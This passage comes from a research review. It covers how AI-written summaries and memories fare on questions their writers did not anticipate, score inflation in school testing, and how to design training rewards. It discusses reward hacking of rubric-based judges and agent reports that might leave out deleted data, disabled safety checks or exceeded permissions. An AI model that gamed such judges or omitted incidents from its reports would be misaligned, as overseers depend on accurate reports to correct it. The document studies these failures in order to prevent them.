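|---|---|---|
| No compression | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| SnapKV | −13.0 | −14.7 |
| Ada-KV | −11.0 | −15.3 |
| VarRate | −3.5 | −5.5 |

The first row shows that moving the question did no harm by itself. The losses came from compressing without the question. VarRate estimates importance the same way as SnapKV, but it stores every token, with more detail for those that seem important and less for the rest. A token that turns out to matter later is therefore still available, though it may be stored less precisely.

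Another approach, KVzip, keeps the tokens that best allow the model to reconstruct the document, instead of relying on the end of the prompt. When the question came later, KVzip scored slightly higher on average than VarRate, 55.9 to 54.0, and the uncompressed cache scored 59.1. But KVzip more than quadrupled the time needed to process the document, while VarRate added 44%.

Expected Attention, a method that forecasts what will be needed to answer future questions, did worse than either, averaging 29.5. Esmat and colleagues think this is because it bases its forecast on a prompt that ordinarily contains the question.

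### Training the writer or the reader

The gaps described so far come from choices about one document, but training can create a gap that affects every text a model writes or reads afterwards. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemLife*, using memories of video from wearable cameras such as smart glasses. A writer model turns each 30-second clip into a paragraph without seeing any questions. A reader model later searches the paragraphs to answer questions like "Where did I put my passport?"

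The researchers trained the models on questions about six people's recordings from the SuperMemory-VQA benchmark. They tested the models on two other people's recordings from that benchmark, and on EgoLifeQA, a benchmark with a much longer recording. In some runs they trained only the writer, and in others only the reader.

| Model trained | Accuracy on new people, same benchmark | Accuracy on the other benchmark |
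|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.5% | 52.8% |
| Writer | 60.4% | 56.6% |
| Reader, rewarded for right answers and for finding evidence | 61.0% | 51.4% |
| Reader, rewarded for right answers only | 66.1% | 49.8% |

The reader that scored highest on the first benchmark scored lowest on the second. It had learned to answer after a single search, which may often be enough for recordings averaging four hours but not for those averaging 23 hours. Xiong and colleagues conclude that trained readers more readily specialize in the training questions and videos, while a better memory can help different readers. The second benchmark has only 500 questions, so the readers' small losses there could be due to chance. Still, their gains on the first benchmark did not carry over.

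Every question in the table was new to the models. A tester who used only new people from the first benchmark would have chosen the last reader and missed the problem.

The researchers also tested the writer's memories with a larger reader. Training the writer still raised the score by 4.2 points on EgoLifeQA but made no detectable difference on SuperMemory-VQA. By the three-part split, the second result suggests that the gain there was confined to the original reader. But a better memory had little room to help, because the larger reader already scored 66.7% with the untrained writer's memories and only 68.2% with the original evidence.

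Some of the gain depended on the wording of the questions. The training questions and the memories were both in the first person. When the researchers reworded the SuperMemory-VQA test questions in the third person, the trained writer's advantage fell from 3.9 points to 0.3. People talking to their own glasses will usually say "I", so this drop matters less than it seems to.

The writer's average also doesn't show that accuracy fell on some kinds of question. On SuperMemory-VQA, accuracy rose from 63% to 80% on questions about past conversations but fell from 44% to 39% on questions about visual details, the category with the fewest training examples. In one case, someone asked what brand a microwave was. The untrained writer had recorded that it was a Frigidaire, while the trained writer had recorded only that it was stainless steel.

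### When the gap matters

Losing the brand of a microwave is a defect in a memory meant for answering any question its owner asks, but it would be harmless in a note that someone wrote to answer a question about dinner and then threw away.

Zhang and colleagues' system, CoMem, makes that kind of throwaway artifact. It reads a document together with a question and compresses them into a short series of numerical vectors, which a model uses to answer the question. Training rewards it for compressing the same document differently for different questions. With text compressed to a quarter of its original length, CoMem answered 69% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% for the best method tested that compressed without using the question. A version made for one question would presumably do badly on others, but CoMem makes a new version for each question.

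A text used once for a stated question has no held-out gap of this kind. Its intended distribution contains only that question, so every fresh draw produces the same one. The text will still do worse on other questions about the source, but those questions have no weight in that distribution.

The two summaries by gpt-6.1-sol show how much the intended use matters. The summary for the known question was 10.3 points better on that question and 10.2 points worse on the later ones. If *p* is the known question's share of the total weight, the tailored summary is the better choice when

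10.3 × *p* > 10.2 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is more than about one half. If nobody will ask anything else, *p* is 1 and tailoring gains 10.3 points. If ten equally important questions will follow, *p* is 1/11 and tailoring loses about 8 points on average. The summary and its 20-point difference between known and later questions are the same in both cases.

A tester therefore can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether a text is defective. They also have to know how long people will use it and what they will ask. Even the second login note would be fine if the programmer needed only those four answers from it.

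The gap does less harm if the source still exists and the reader can tell when to go back to it. In the Pushkin example the reader could tell, and gave a probability of 0.00 that the two remaining sentences contained the information needed to answer the later question.

Such checks helped much less on average. Yao and colleagues calculated that accuracy on all later questions would rise from 67% to 74% if the reader went back to the full paragraph for the quarter of them where the text seemed least sufficient. But going back for a random quarter would raise it to 73%.

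The customer-service agents did no better. When the reader could fetch missing passages from the record, it answered 69.1% of the later questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when it had the full record. The main difficulty was choosing which passages to fetch. Fetching didn't save any reading either. The reader went back to the record for about 73% of the questions and, counting both the first reading and these repeat readings, read slightly more text per question than the full record contained.

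## Whether to announce the questions: evidence from school testing

Schools have been deciding what to tell people about upcoming questions for far longer than AI developers have. A mathematics test might ask 40 of the thousands of possible questions on a subject. Teachers can focus their lessons on the subject or on the 40 questions, which they can largely predict after a few years. Researchers have also given the same students a second test that nobody prepared them for, which provides evidence of how much of a gain on the first test carries over to the second.

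E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop standardized achievement tests, warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) quotes the warning and argues that test makers have still done little about it, even though American schools and teachers now face penalties for low scores.

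James Popham, a testing specialist at UCLA, distinguished two things that people call teaching to the test. In curriculum teaching, the teacher aims at the knowledge and skills the test represents. In item teaching, the teacher builds lessons around the test's actual questions or close copies. Suppose a test includes a question on the area of a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 4. A class that has practiced on dozens of nearly identical triangles will probably answer correctly, but those answers are weak evidence that the students could work out how much cloth a triangular sail needs.

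### What teachers do to raise scores

Koretz's categories are finer than Popham's, and they range from better teaching to fraud.

| What teachers do | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more time, work harder or find better methods | An extra lesson each week on fractions | Rises because students know more |
| Reallocate | More geometry and less statistics, because the test has little statistics | Can rise more than knowledge of the subject |
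| Coach | Have students memorize a triangle that the test keeps using | Usually rises more than knowledge |
| Cheat | Correct students' answer sheets | Rises without any learning |

Writers have similar options. A writer who drops the CORS policy from the login note to make room for the endpoint is reallocating. One who adopts confident phrases that a judge model scores highly is coaching, and one who copies leaked answers is cheating.

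Reallocation can be an improvement, if teachers move time from a trivial topic to an important one. To separate the good cases from the bad, Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give each element of performance two weights. The test weight of element *i* is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

where ζ is the test score and πᵢ is how well the student does on that element. So λᵢ measures how much the score moves when performance on the element changes a little. The inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion that people want to draw, and it plays the same part as *W*(*q*) does for a text.

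Suppose geometry and statistics each make up half of what a school wants students to know, but geometry makes up 80% of the test. Students start at 60% on both topics. The teacher then moves lessons from statistics to geometry, and students now score 80% on geometry and 40% on statistics. The test score rises from 60% to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%, while knowledge of the whole subject stays at 60%. Each topic's result is accurate, so the 12 points of inflation come entirely from how the test weights the topics.

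Coaching can distort the score even on a single topic. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, and one test-preparation book for Massachusetts advised students to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who does this can find the third side of a right triangle without knowing the theorem. Changing the topics' weights would not help, because the geometry score itself no longer measures knowledge of geometry.

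Both methods depend on the test being predictable. Koretz describes an eighth-grade standard in New York on applying percentages to taxes, discounts, interest and similar sums. Of the 12 questions the state asked about it over five years, 11 took one of two forms. Students had to multiply a quantity by a percentage, and in one form they then had to add or subtract the result. A seventh-grade standard required students to compare numbers in scientific notation. In four of five questions, they had to pick the largest of four powers-of-ten expressions, so a teacher could tell them to choose the one with the biggest exponent and, in a tie, the biggest number in front.

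The choice of topics was predictable too. In New York's first four years of testing, one eighth-grade algebra standard came up six times and another never did, although nothing in the curriculum indicated which mattered more. Koretz reports that Jennings and Bearak (2014), who studied results on individual questions, found larger gains on material that had counted heavily on earlier years' tests. We would expect this if teachers had noticed the pattern, though they may also have favored some of this material because it was important.

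Test makers have reasons to repeat questions. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, and similar questions make it easier to compare one year with the next. Parents and teachers may also protest if an important exam contains surprises. Repetition makes comparisons between years more precise, but it can also make them wrong.

### Gains that disappear on another test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) carried out the first direct study of score inflation, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, in a large, poor urban school district that they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in randomly chosen classrooms across 36 schools.

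The district reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7, for example, means the level of an average student in the seventh month of third grade. The figures below are for mathematics at the median school.

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's last year with it | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

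Scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, then recovered within four years. But on Test C, students in 1990 did four months worse than students in 1986. Test B also used more recent national averages, so students had to do better to get the same grade equivalent. After the researchers adjusted for this, the 1990 grade equivalent on Test C was about 3.7, six months below the one on Test B.

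Unlike mathematics scores, reading scores hardly recovered after falling by eight months when the test changed, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on the two reading tests. This fits the idea that preparation had raised the mathematics scores, since reading scores had barely risen. It also means that four years of pressure on teachers need not inflate every score.

Because Tests B and C might have covered different mathematics, the researchers had also written a third test that matched Test B's content but not its format. Some of its questions were open-ended, and some had several right answers. To allow for the harder format, they first worked out how scores on the new test corresponded to scores on Test B in two other districts, one with little pressure over scores and one that used a different test. After this adjustment, 707 students in the original district scored 15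 percentile points, or seven months, lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B.

Later studies found larger differences where the penalties were heavier. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and punish schools based on their scores on a new state test. The legislature required the test to follow the same outline as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for schools. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

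### Whether cheating explains it

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argues that lax security, not high stakes, inflates test scores. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, found that every American state reported elementary school scores above the national average, which is impossible if the average is accurate and current. Cannell blamed dishonest educators and poor security. Phelps complains that later researchers cited Cannell's data but ignored his explanation.

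The arrangements were open to abuse. School districts bought many of these tests off the shelf and ran them without outside supervision. In South Carolina, teachers could look through the booklets for one such test before test day, and the state didn't change the questions every year. The state kept the booklets for its high school graduation exam sealed, and outsiders supervised that exam. The scores Cannell found suspicious came from the test teachers could see in advance, which had no formal consequences for anybody.

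Phelps also analyzed Cannell's figures. He measured inflation as how far a state's scores stood above the national midpoint, after subtracting the state's lead or deficit on NAEP. Average inflation was 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. But security had no detectable effect in a regression on the 20 states with complete data that controlled for stakes, general achievement and whether states changed their questions. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one his explanation implies. States with high-stakes tests had 6.5 points less inflation, a result that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

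These figures are weak evidence. Phelps concedes that the regression is a poor test of the security explanation, because a state could describe its precautions for one test while its inflated scores came from another. The same problem affects his result on stakes, which relates inflation on an ordinary commercial test to the presence of a different, high-stakes test in the same state.

His criticisms of the 1991 study are better. Nobody can repeat it, because the researchers never named the district or the tests. They called the program high-stakes because people in the district perceived it that way. Koretz later confirmed that teachers there felt strong pressure but faced no concrete penalties. Students may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count.

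To check for some of this, the researchers gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's testing. If teachers had leaked the official questions or altered answer sheets, or if students had stopped trying, scores on the parallel form should have been lower. The median student was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both forms, and the reading and vocabulary results differed by only two percentile points, in opposite directions. Koretz and colleagues admit that practice on the first form might have hidden a small drop, and the sample was small and did better than the district as a whole. Still, cheating probably doesn't explain the gap of six or seven months between tests, because it should have produced a gap between the forms too.

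Phelps takes the same result as evidence that the stakes were never real, because real stakes should have made students try harder on the official form. He may be right about the students, but the study's explanation depends only on teachers having cared about the scores.

His other main argument is that coaching hardly works. In one review, commercial courses for the SAT, a college admissions test, raised scores by only about 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. But short courses for teenagers who want to get into college are quite different from years of lessons shaped by a state test, and evidence from them doesn't cover reallocation.

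Phelps also asks why anyone should expect students to do equally well on two tests that different people wrote. He compared four states' early-grade standards for data and probability and found many topics that only one or two of the states taught. If a school was never supposed to teach permutations, a low score on permutations doesn't show that its other scores are inflated. Koretz disagrees with Phelps about the intended distribution. He imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The employer expects the same mathematics from all of them, whichever standards their schools followed.

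Cheating probably caused some of what Cannell found. But the New York questions show that scores can rise without it. The state published its questions after each test, so anyone could study the pattern, even if the next test was kept secure.

### Hiding audit questions in the test

Comparing two tests is awkward, as the 1991 study shows, because they may differ in content and in how hard students try. Koretz and Béguin suggest instead adding audit items to the ordinary test, which are questions on material the test is supposed to cover that avoid its usual patterns. Content audit items cover topics the test has neglected, while style audit items ask about familiar topics in an unfamiliar way. If every question on the Pythagorean theorem has used a 3:4:5 triangle, a style audit item might give students a calculator and a triangle whose third side isn't a whole number.

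*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials, all on New York's mathematics tests. The state was a good place to try the idea because its scores were already known to be inflated. The average eighth-grade score had risen nearly seven times as much in the program's first three years as the state's NAEP score did in a four-year span that included them.

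The first trial put six audit items into forms that the state was using to try out new questions. The samples were small, and students had little reason to make an effort. The second put up to four audit items into each form of the real test. Before the third, the state had lengthened its tests and begun to cover standards it had never tested before, so the researchers used the questions on those standards as the audit.

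Lower scores on the audit items could have meant only that those items were harder, so to detect inflation the researchers checked whether the gap between ordinary and audit items was wider for the students teachers had most reason to coach. This is much like comparing a tailored text's held-out gap with a plain text's. One such group was students who had scored just below the passing mark the year before, because a small gain by them would improve the school's record. In many of the trials the gap was wider for these students, and for students in poorer schools, but a number of trials showed no such difference. Each student answered so few audit items that a trial could easily have missed a real difference. The method seems able to detect inflation, but not yet reliably enough to judge a single school.

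### Lazear's argument for announcing the questions

The economist Edward Lazear showed that predictable questions can sometimes make people learn more. His 2004 working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (published in a journal in 2006), starts with a city that has too few police to patrol all its roads and must decide whether to tell drivers where the police are.

Suppose speeding on a mile of road is worth 1 to a driver, and the fine is 5. If police secretly patrol a tenth of the road, the expected fine on any mile is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is less than 1, so everyone speeds everywhere. If the city announces the patrols, drivers slow down on that tenth, where the fine is certain, and speed on the rest. If police secretly patrol three-tenths of the road, the expected fine is 1.5, and nobody speeds.

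| Share of road patrolled | Expected fine if secret | Road where drivers obey, if secret | Road where drivers obey, if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | None | 10% |
| 30% | 1.5 | All | 30% |

In general, if *V* is the gain from speeding on a mile, *K* the fine and *G*/*Z* the share of miles patrolled, announcing is better when

*K* × *G*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

With these numbers, the dividing line is 20% of the road. If *V* were greater than *K*, drivers would speed even past a police car they could see, and neither policy would work.

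The city can also announce only roughly where the patrols will be. With patrols for a tenth of the road, it could say that they will all be somewhere on a particular 45% of it. The expected fine there is 5 × 0.1/0.45, or about 1.11, so drivers obey on 45% of the road, compared with 10% if they know the exact places. Lazear allows for this in his general model and gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada.

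For an exam, the miles become items of knowledge and the patrols become questions. *V* is the effort of learning an item, and *K* is what a student loses by not knowing the answer to a question. If there are *m* questions about a subject with *n* items, students who don't know the questions in advance will study everything when *K* × *m*/*n* is more than *V*, and will otherwise study nothing. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the questions when learning is hard or there are few questions, and keep them secret when learning is easy or there are many. This may be why young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students are told only which books an exam will cover.

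Real items differ in difficulty, so Lazear also considers a subject in which the effort of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1. The subject has 100 items, the test has 10 questions, and the penalty is 0.5. Students learn an item if the effort is less than the expected penalty, which is 0.05 when the questions are secret and 0.5 when the teacher announces them. In one version, most items are hard, and the share that take less effort than *x* is *x*². In the other, most are easy, and the share is 2*x* − *x*². The table shows how many of the 100 items an average student then learns.

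| Subject | Questions secret | Questions announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard items | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mostly easy items | 9.75 | 7.5 |

Announcing the questions makes students learn ten times as much in the hard subject and about a quarter less in the easy one. Naming a wider area without the exact questions doesn't help in the hard subject, because spreading the penalty over that area reduces learning more than the extra coverage increases it.

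Lazear asks how to get people to learn, which is a separate question from whether the score is accurate. In the easy subject, students who know the questions get 75% on the exam but know only 7.5% of the subject. When the questions are secret, students get about 10% on average and know about 10% of the subject. In Kane's terms, a school could make good use of the test by announcing the questions, but interpreting the score as a measure of the whole subject would be invalid.

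### Whether the argument applies to a trained writer

Lazear wrote about people who weigh effort against penalties, so everything in this part about writer models is inference. A writer model's intended questions would correspond to the road, and the probes would correspond to the patrols.

The comparison fails first because a driver can obey the law everywhere, but a writer with a strict length limit can't cover everything, however well the tester hides the probes. The writer also has no reason to leave space unused. In the earlier example of a note with room for 20 facts, it fills the note whether or not it knows the probes, and knowing them only changes which facts go in. Announcing the questions is justified by the danger that people will otherwise learn nothing, and that danger doesn't arise here.

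If training rewards brevity, as it does for the memories of Wang and colleagues, keeping the questions secret can lead a writer to write nothing. Suppose readers might ask any of 100 questions, the tester picks 10 of them, and the score is the share answered correctly. Including a fact that answers one question has a one-in-ten chance of raising the score by 0.1, so it adds 0.01 on average. If the extra words reduce the brevity bonus by 0.02, the best strategy is to write nothing. If the writer knew the 10 questions, each fact that answered one would add 0.1, so the writer would include it.

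Using more probes would not raise the expected gain from including a fact. With 50 probes, a fact has a one-in-two chance of being useful but raises the score by only 0.02 when it is, so including it still adds 0.01 on average. In Lazear's model each extra question adds to the total penalty, but here the score is an average, so each probe counts for less as the number grows. Extra probes make the score less noisy without giving the writer more reason to cover additional facts.

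Tripling the weight on correct answers is a simpler remedy than announcing the probes. Each fact is then worth 0.03, which is enough to justify including it. In Lazear's example, the city treats the fine as fixed, and an individual school can't decide how much a college cares about exam results. But a designer sets both the reward and the brevity bonus, so low stakes are rarely a good reason to reveal the probes.

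A struggling writer may be a better parallel to the learners in Lazear's analysis who find learning hard. If a model writes eight versions of a memory and a reader can't answer any question from any of them, all eight score zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Telling the writer what kinds of question to expect could raise some versions above zero. This would be like telling drivers which stretch of highway is patrolled but not where the patrols are. The designer could withdraw the hint later.

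Probes are also easy to produce, since a language model can write them, and in Lazear's model secrecy works better when questions are easy to produce. But his result depends on the assumption that questions could cover any part of the material, just as police patrols could be anywhere on the road. If one language model generates every probe from the same instructions, adding more may only test the same parts of the material again.

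Secrecy also has to last. If the city patrols three-tenths of the road in secret but never moves the police, drivers who use the road every day will find out where the police are and obey only there, just as if the city had announced it. Lazear similarly notes that higher stakes on an exam give people more reason to find out what it will cover.

A model in training is tested very often, so if each source always comes with the same probes, the model could eventually learn the answers from its rewards alone. Drawing new probes each time would make this much harder, but the model could still learn that the answers are usually dates, since that would be true of the new probes too. New York wrote new percentage questions for five years, and two routines were still enough to answer 11 of the 12. To find out whether a writer has learned such a routine, a tester needs questions of a kind that has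 never counted before, like those in the third New York trial.

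## Choosing what the objective should reward

Schools mostly have to accept the state's test, but a designer who trains a writer chooses the questions, their weights and what the writer knows about them. The designer can easily make these choices by accident. For example, if the only available questions come from a benchmark, training on them makes the benchmark's questions the intended distribution, even if nobody would defend that choice.

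### A design procedure

1. Name the readers and the later uses. A programmer will read the login note tomorrow, and the security team might read it next month. Record how long the text will last and whether anyone will keep the source.
2. Write down the intended distribution before scoring anything. Ten or twenty kinds of question, each with a rough frequency and cost, are enough to start with.
3. Decide what the writer may see. It should normally know the readers, the kinds of question and their weights. It should see exact questions only if readers have really asked them in advance.
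4. Draw the probes in proportion to their weights, with new ones for each source. Set others aside for the final test, preferably from a different question writer, because picking the best of many texts inflates its score on the questions used to pick it.
5. Check a sample of the finished texts for claims that the source doesn't support.
6. Compare the distribution with what readers go on to ask. If the two have drifted apart, revise the distribution first and then draw new probes from it.

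A designer has to choose the distribution before writing the probes, because a designer who starts with the probes will tend to describe whatever they cover as the goal.

Probes need testing too. Fei and colleagues gave their judge five answers to each probe: the reference answer, a paraphrase, a partly correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and a refusal. They checked that the judge gave the first two full credit, the partly correct answer some credit and the others none. They also aimed their probes at known memory failures, such as losing a "not" or dropping a small detail because a bigger topic dominated the conversation.

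Showing the question writer more of the source didn't help. A model that saw the whole history used 33 times as much input as one that saw only the current stretch and the facts from the previous two. The model with less context extracted facts with 25% more proper nouns and 59% more numbers, which make questions more exact.

### Combining known and fresh questions

A simple reward for a text is

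*R* = *s* × *K* + (1 − *s*) × *F* − λ × *U*

*K* is the score on questions the writer knew, *F* is the score on fresh ones, and *U* is the share of the text's claims that the source doesn't support. The designer chooses *s*, between 0 and 1, and λ, the size of the penalty.

Suppose a focused text scores 0.95 on the known questions and 0.55 on fresh ones, while a broad text scores 0.80 and 0.75. Neither makes unsupported claims. The focused text is 0.15 better on known questions and 0.20 worse on fresh ones. If *s* is the weight on known questions and 1 − *s* is the weight on fresh ones, the focused text scores higher overall when 0.15 × *s* is greater than 0.20 × (1 − *s*), or when *s* is more than about 0.57.

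| *s* | Focused text | Broad text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Let *p* be the share of real use, counted by weight, that known questions will make up. The text's value to its readers is then *p* × *K* + (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the reward matches this only when *s* equals *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.3 but the designer sets *s* to 0.7. The reward then favors the focused text, worth 0.67 to readers, over the broad one, worth 0.765. A designer who scores only known questions has set *s* to 1, perhaps without noticing.

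A rough estimate of *p* is enough here. The broad text is the better choice whenever *p* is below one half, so the choice is the same at 10% as at 40%.

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a writer in a similar way. The writer summarizes a record of someone's answers to questions, and a second model uses the summary to predict answers. The reward covers both reconstructing the answers in the record and predicting other answers, which may be held out or still to come.

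*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives no reason to replace weights based on importance with weights based on how much the writer can still learn from each question. It reports a test of a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's attempts differ most. The method scored 27.0% on an outside medical benchmark, compared with 28.2% for ordinary weights, though the difference is small and comes from a single run.

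The mix of rewards can change during training, provided that training ends with only the reward for the final result. Jeong and colleagues combined that reward with their prediction and grounding rewards, which score every update of the summary. The summaries scored 66.4 on the questions about papers when they faded out the extra rewards around the middle of training, compared with 57.1 when they kept them at full strength throughout.

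The penalty matters most when scores are close. At *s* = 0.6, the focused text scores 0.79 and the broad one 0.78. If 10% of the focused text's claims lack support and λ is 0.5, the penalty lowers its score by 0.05, to below the broad text's.

A support check can also help with new questions. Xiong and colleagues trained their video-memory writer with and without a reward for staying faithful to the video. On new people from the benchmark used in training, readers scored 60.4% with this reward and 60.0% without it. On the other benchmark, they scored 56.6% with it and 51.4% without it, below the 52.8% they scored with the untrained writer's memories. Chance may explain part of that difference, but a designer who looked only at the familiar benchmark would have concluded that the support check hardly helped.

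Xiong and colleagues multiply their rewards, so a text with no support earns nothing. If they added them, a writer could make up for an invented claim by answering more questions correctly. Multiplying gave slightly better accuracy than adding, by 1.4 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on the other.

### Three artifacts

#### A reply to one stated question

Suppose a buyer asks which of four suppliers would be cheapest for 500 units. The writer should see the question, and *s* should be 1. The reply doesn't need to mention the suppliers' history, and a tester who marked it down for omitting it would be measuring the wrong thing. If follow-up questions made up a quarter of the weight, *s* would be 0.75 and the focused text would still score best.

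Training should pair each new source with a new question, so the writer learns to answer questions in general. The support check still applies, since the buyer may need to see the prices behind the answer.

#### An agent's lasting memory

The designer knows in advance some of the questions an assistant will have to answer from its memory of the user, such as what the user's name and current project are. If these make up 20% of real use (*s* = 0.2), the broad text scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. The writer should know what kinds of question people ask, but the probes should be new for every stretch of conversation.

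The memory will also keep growing unless something discourages it. Besides using trap probes, Fei and colleagues penalize growth in the memory relative to the length of the source conversation. Each memory system can grow by a certain amount without penalty, but the penalty rises steeply after that.

The designer could also do without questions. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summary for how well a model can use it to reconstruct hidden blocks of the history, minus a penalty for length. This avoids the question writer's biases, but it weights every hidden block equally, so small talk counts as much as an allergy. The method is therefore better suited to a designer who has no idea what people will ask than to one who has a few months of logs.

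A designer with several plausible mixes of questions can train on each and compare the results. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) uses this method for models that answer from memories. Its three training runs have identical settings, but one takes its questions from LoCoMo, one from LongMemEval and one from both.

#### A report for an overseer

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's software all week, and a manager reads a report on what it did. The manager usually asks whether the work is finished, whether the tests pass and what it cost. These make up 95% of the questions, and the writer knows them. The other 5% are about serious problems, such as whether the agent deleted data or switched off a safety check.

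If questions were weighted only by frequency, *s* would be 0.95 and the focused text would score much higher. Suppose, though, that a wrong answer about a serious problem does 50 times as much harm as one about routine progress. The routine questions then have a weight of 0.95 and the questions about serious problems 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so *s* should be 0.95/3.45, or about 0.28. With that value, the broad text scores 0.76 and the focused text 0.66. The broad text scores higher whenever a wrong answer about a serious problem does more than about 14 times as much harm as one about routine progress.

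The probes need special care because serious problems are rare. If the agent exceeds its permissions in one week out of a hundred, a report that always says "nothing unusual happened" will be right 99% of the time. The designer can plant incidents in half of the training records, which reduces that report's score to 50%. A writer trained this way might start to report incidents that didn't happen, so the designer should also count false alarms in ordinary weeks.

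The writer can know that the manager cares about permissions and deleted data, but not which incidents the probes cover. Whoever writes the probes should work from the full record of the agent's actions, because the report may omit events the manager needs to know about.

### What the controls cost and miss

| Control | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New probes for every text | Writing and filtering probes for each source | Habits of the question writer |
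| Probes drawn after writing | More model calls in every round of training | Facts that all the compared texts leave out |
| Several question writers | More question writing and filtering | Needs that none of them thought of |
| Several readers or judges | More answering and judging | Badly chosen questions, and errors the readers share |
| Disclosure of what the text was written for | A sentence or two of the budget | Faults in the text itself, and readers who ignore the label |

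Recent training experiments have tested several of these controls, mostly on models that answer medical or scientific questions. A judge model checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the drug's main side effect". These criteria take the place of the probe questions a reader would answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in this setting as overfitting to one brittle set of criteria when many other sets could have been used.

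#### New draws

Yang and colleagues tested the cheapest version of redrawing. At each training step, they ignored a random part of each rubric, so no single criterion was sure to be rewarded. A cheap judge supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, a judge that costs 20 times as much graded the model's answers on a different benchmark.

With the full science rubrics, the better judge's score peaked at around step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points, while the cheap judge's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the better judge's score fell by 16.4 points. Its average over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% with dropping and 50.4% without. On the medical benchmark, the gain from dropping criteria was 2 points.

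Dropping criteria needed no extra judging, because the cheap judge already marked the whole rubric in one call. But it only slowed the decline, and the criteria still came from the same fixed list. On the medical task, dropping 60% of them did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover everything that mattered.

Fei and colleagues went further and wrote new probes for every stretch of conversation. Their trained writer averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 47.7% for the original model. On the one system they had kept out of training, the score rose from 51.0% to 56.9%. The probes may explain much of the gain, but the writer had also learned from a stronger model, and the researchers didn't test the parts of their method separately.

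#### Questions that come after the text

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes creating grading criteria after the model has written its answers. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full credit as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. A model that compares the two answers can notice this difference and turn it into a new criterion.

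By default, they compared eight pairs of answers for each prompt and added about eight criteria to the human-written list. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the trained model won 55.0% of comparisons, up from 46.4% with the human criteria alone. With a correction for length, the gain was much smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Adding a fixed list of generally desirable qualities instead gave 44.4% without the correction.

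This method can also catch habits that nobody expected. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write research reports, using criteria that change as the model changes. When the reports began to include irrelevant computer code, the new criteria penalized it, and fewer reports contained code afterwards.

Rezaei and colleagues told their comparison model to draw every new criterion from one of the two answers. If both login notes leave out the CORS policy, comparing them will never produce a question about it. For summaries and memories, the question writer should therefore read the source as well as the texts being compared.

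*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that the model's outputs already satisfy with checks on the differences that remain. This makes sense for training, but the old questions still matter just as much to readers. If every login note now includes the error code, the designer can stop using training probes to check for it but should keep the question in the final test, in case the writer stops including the code.

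#### More question writers, more judges and a label

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, score each answer against several rubrics that a model generates independently, then average the scores. They also train the rubric-writing model, rewarding it for criteria that differ from one another, separate good answers from bad ones, resemble human-written criteria and help the answering model improve its drafts. They report better results than with fixed rubrics. But because all the rubrics come from one model, averaging reduces random variation between rubrics more than it reduces the model's biases.

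*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) uses several question-writing models to improve a summary of a long document. Together they write 30 questions, ten of each of three types, and another model tries to answer them from the summary alone. The results guide the next draft.

More judges also help detect when the training judge wrongly marks criteria as satisfied. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked its training judges against a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly satisfied criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

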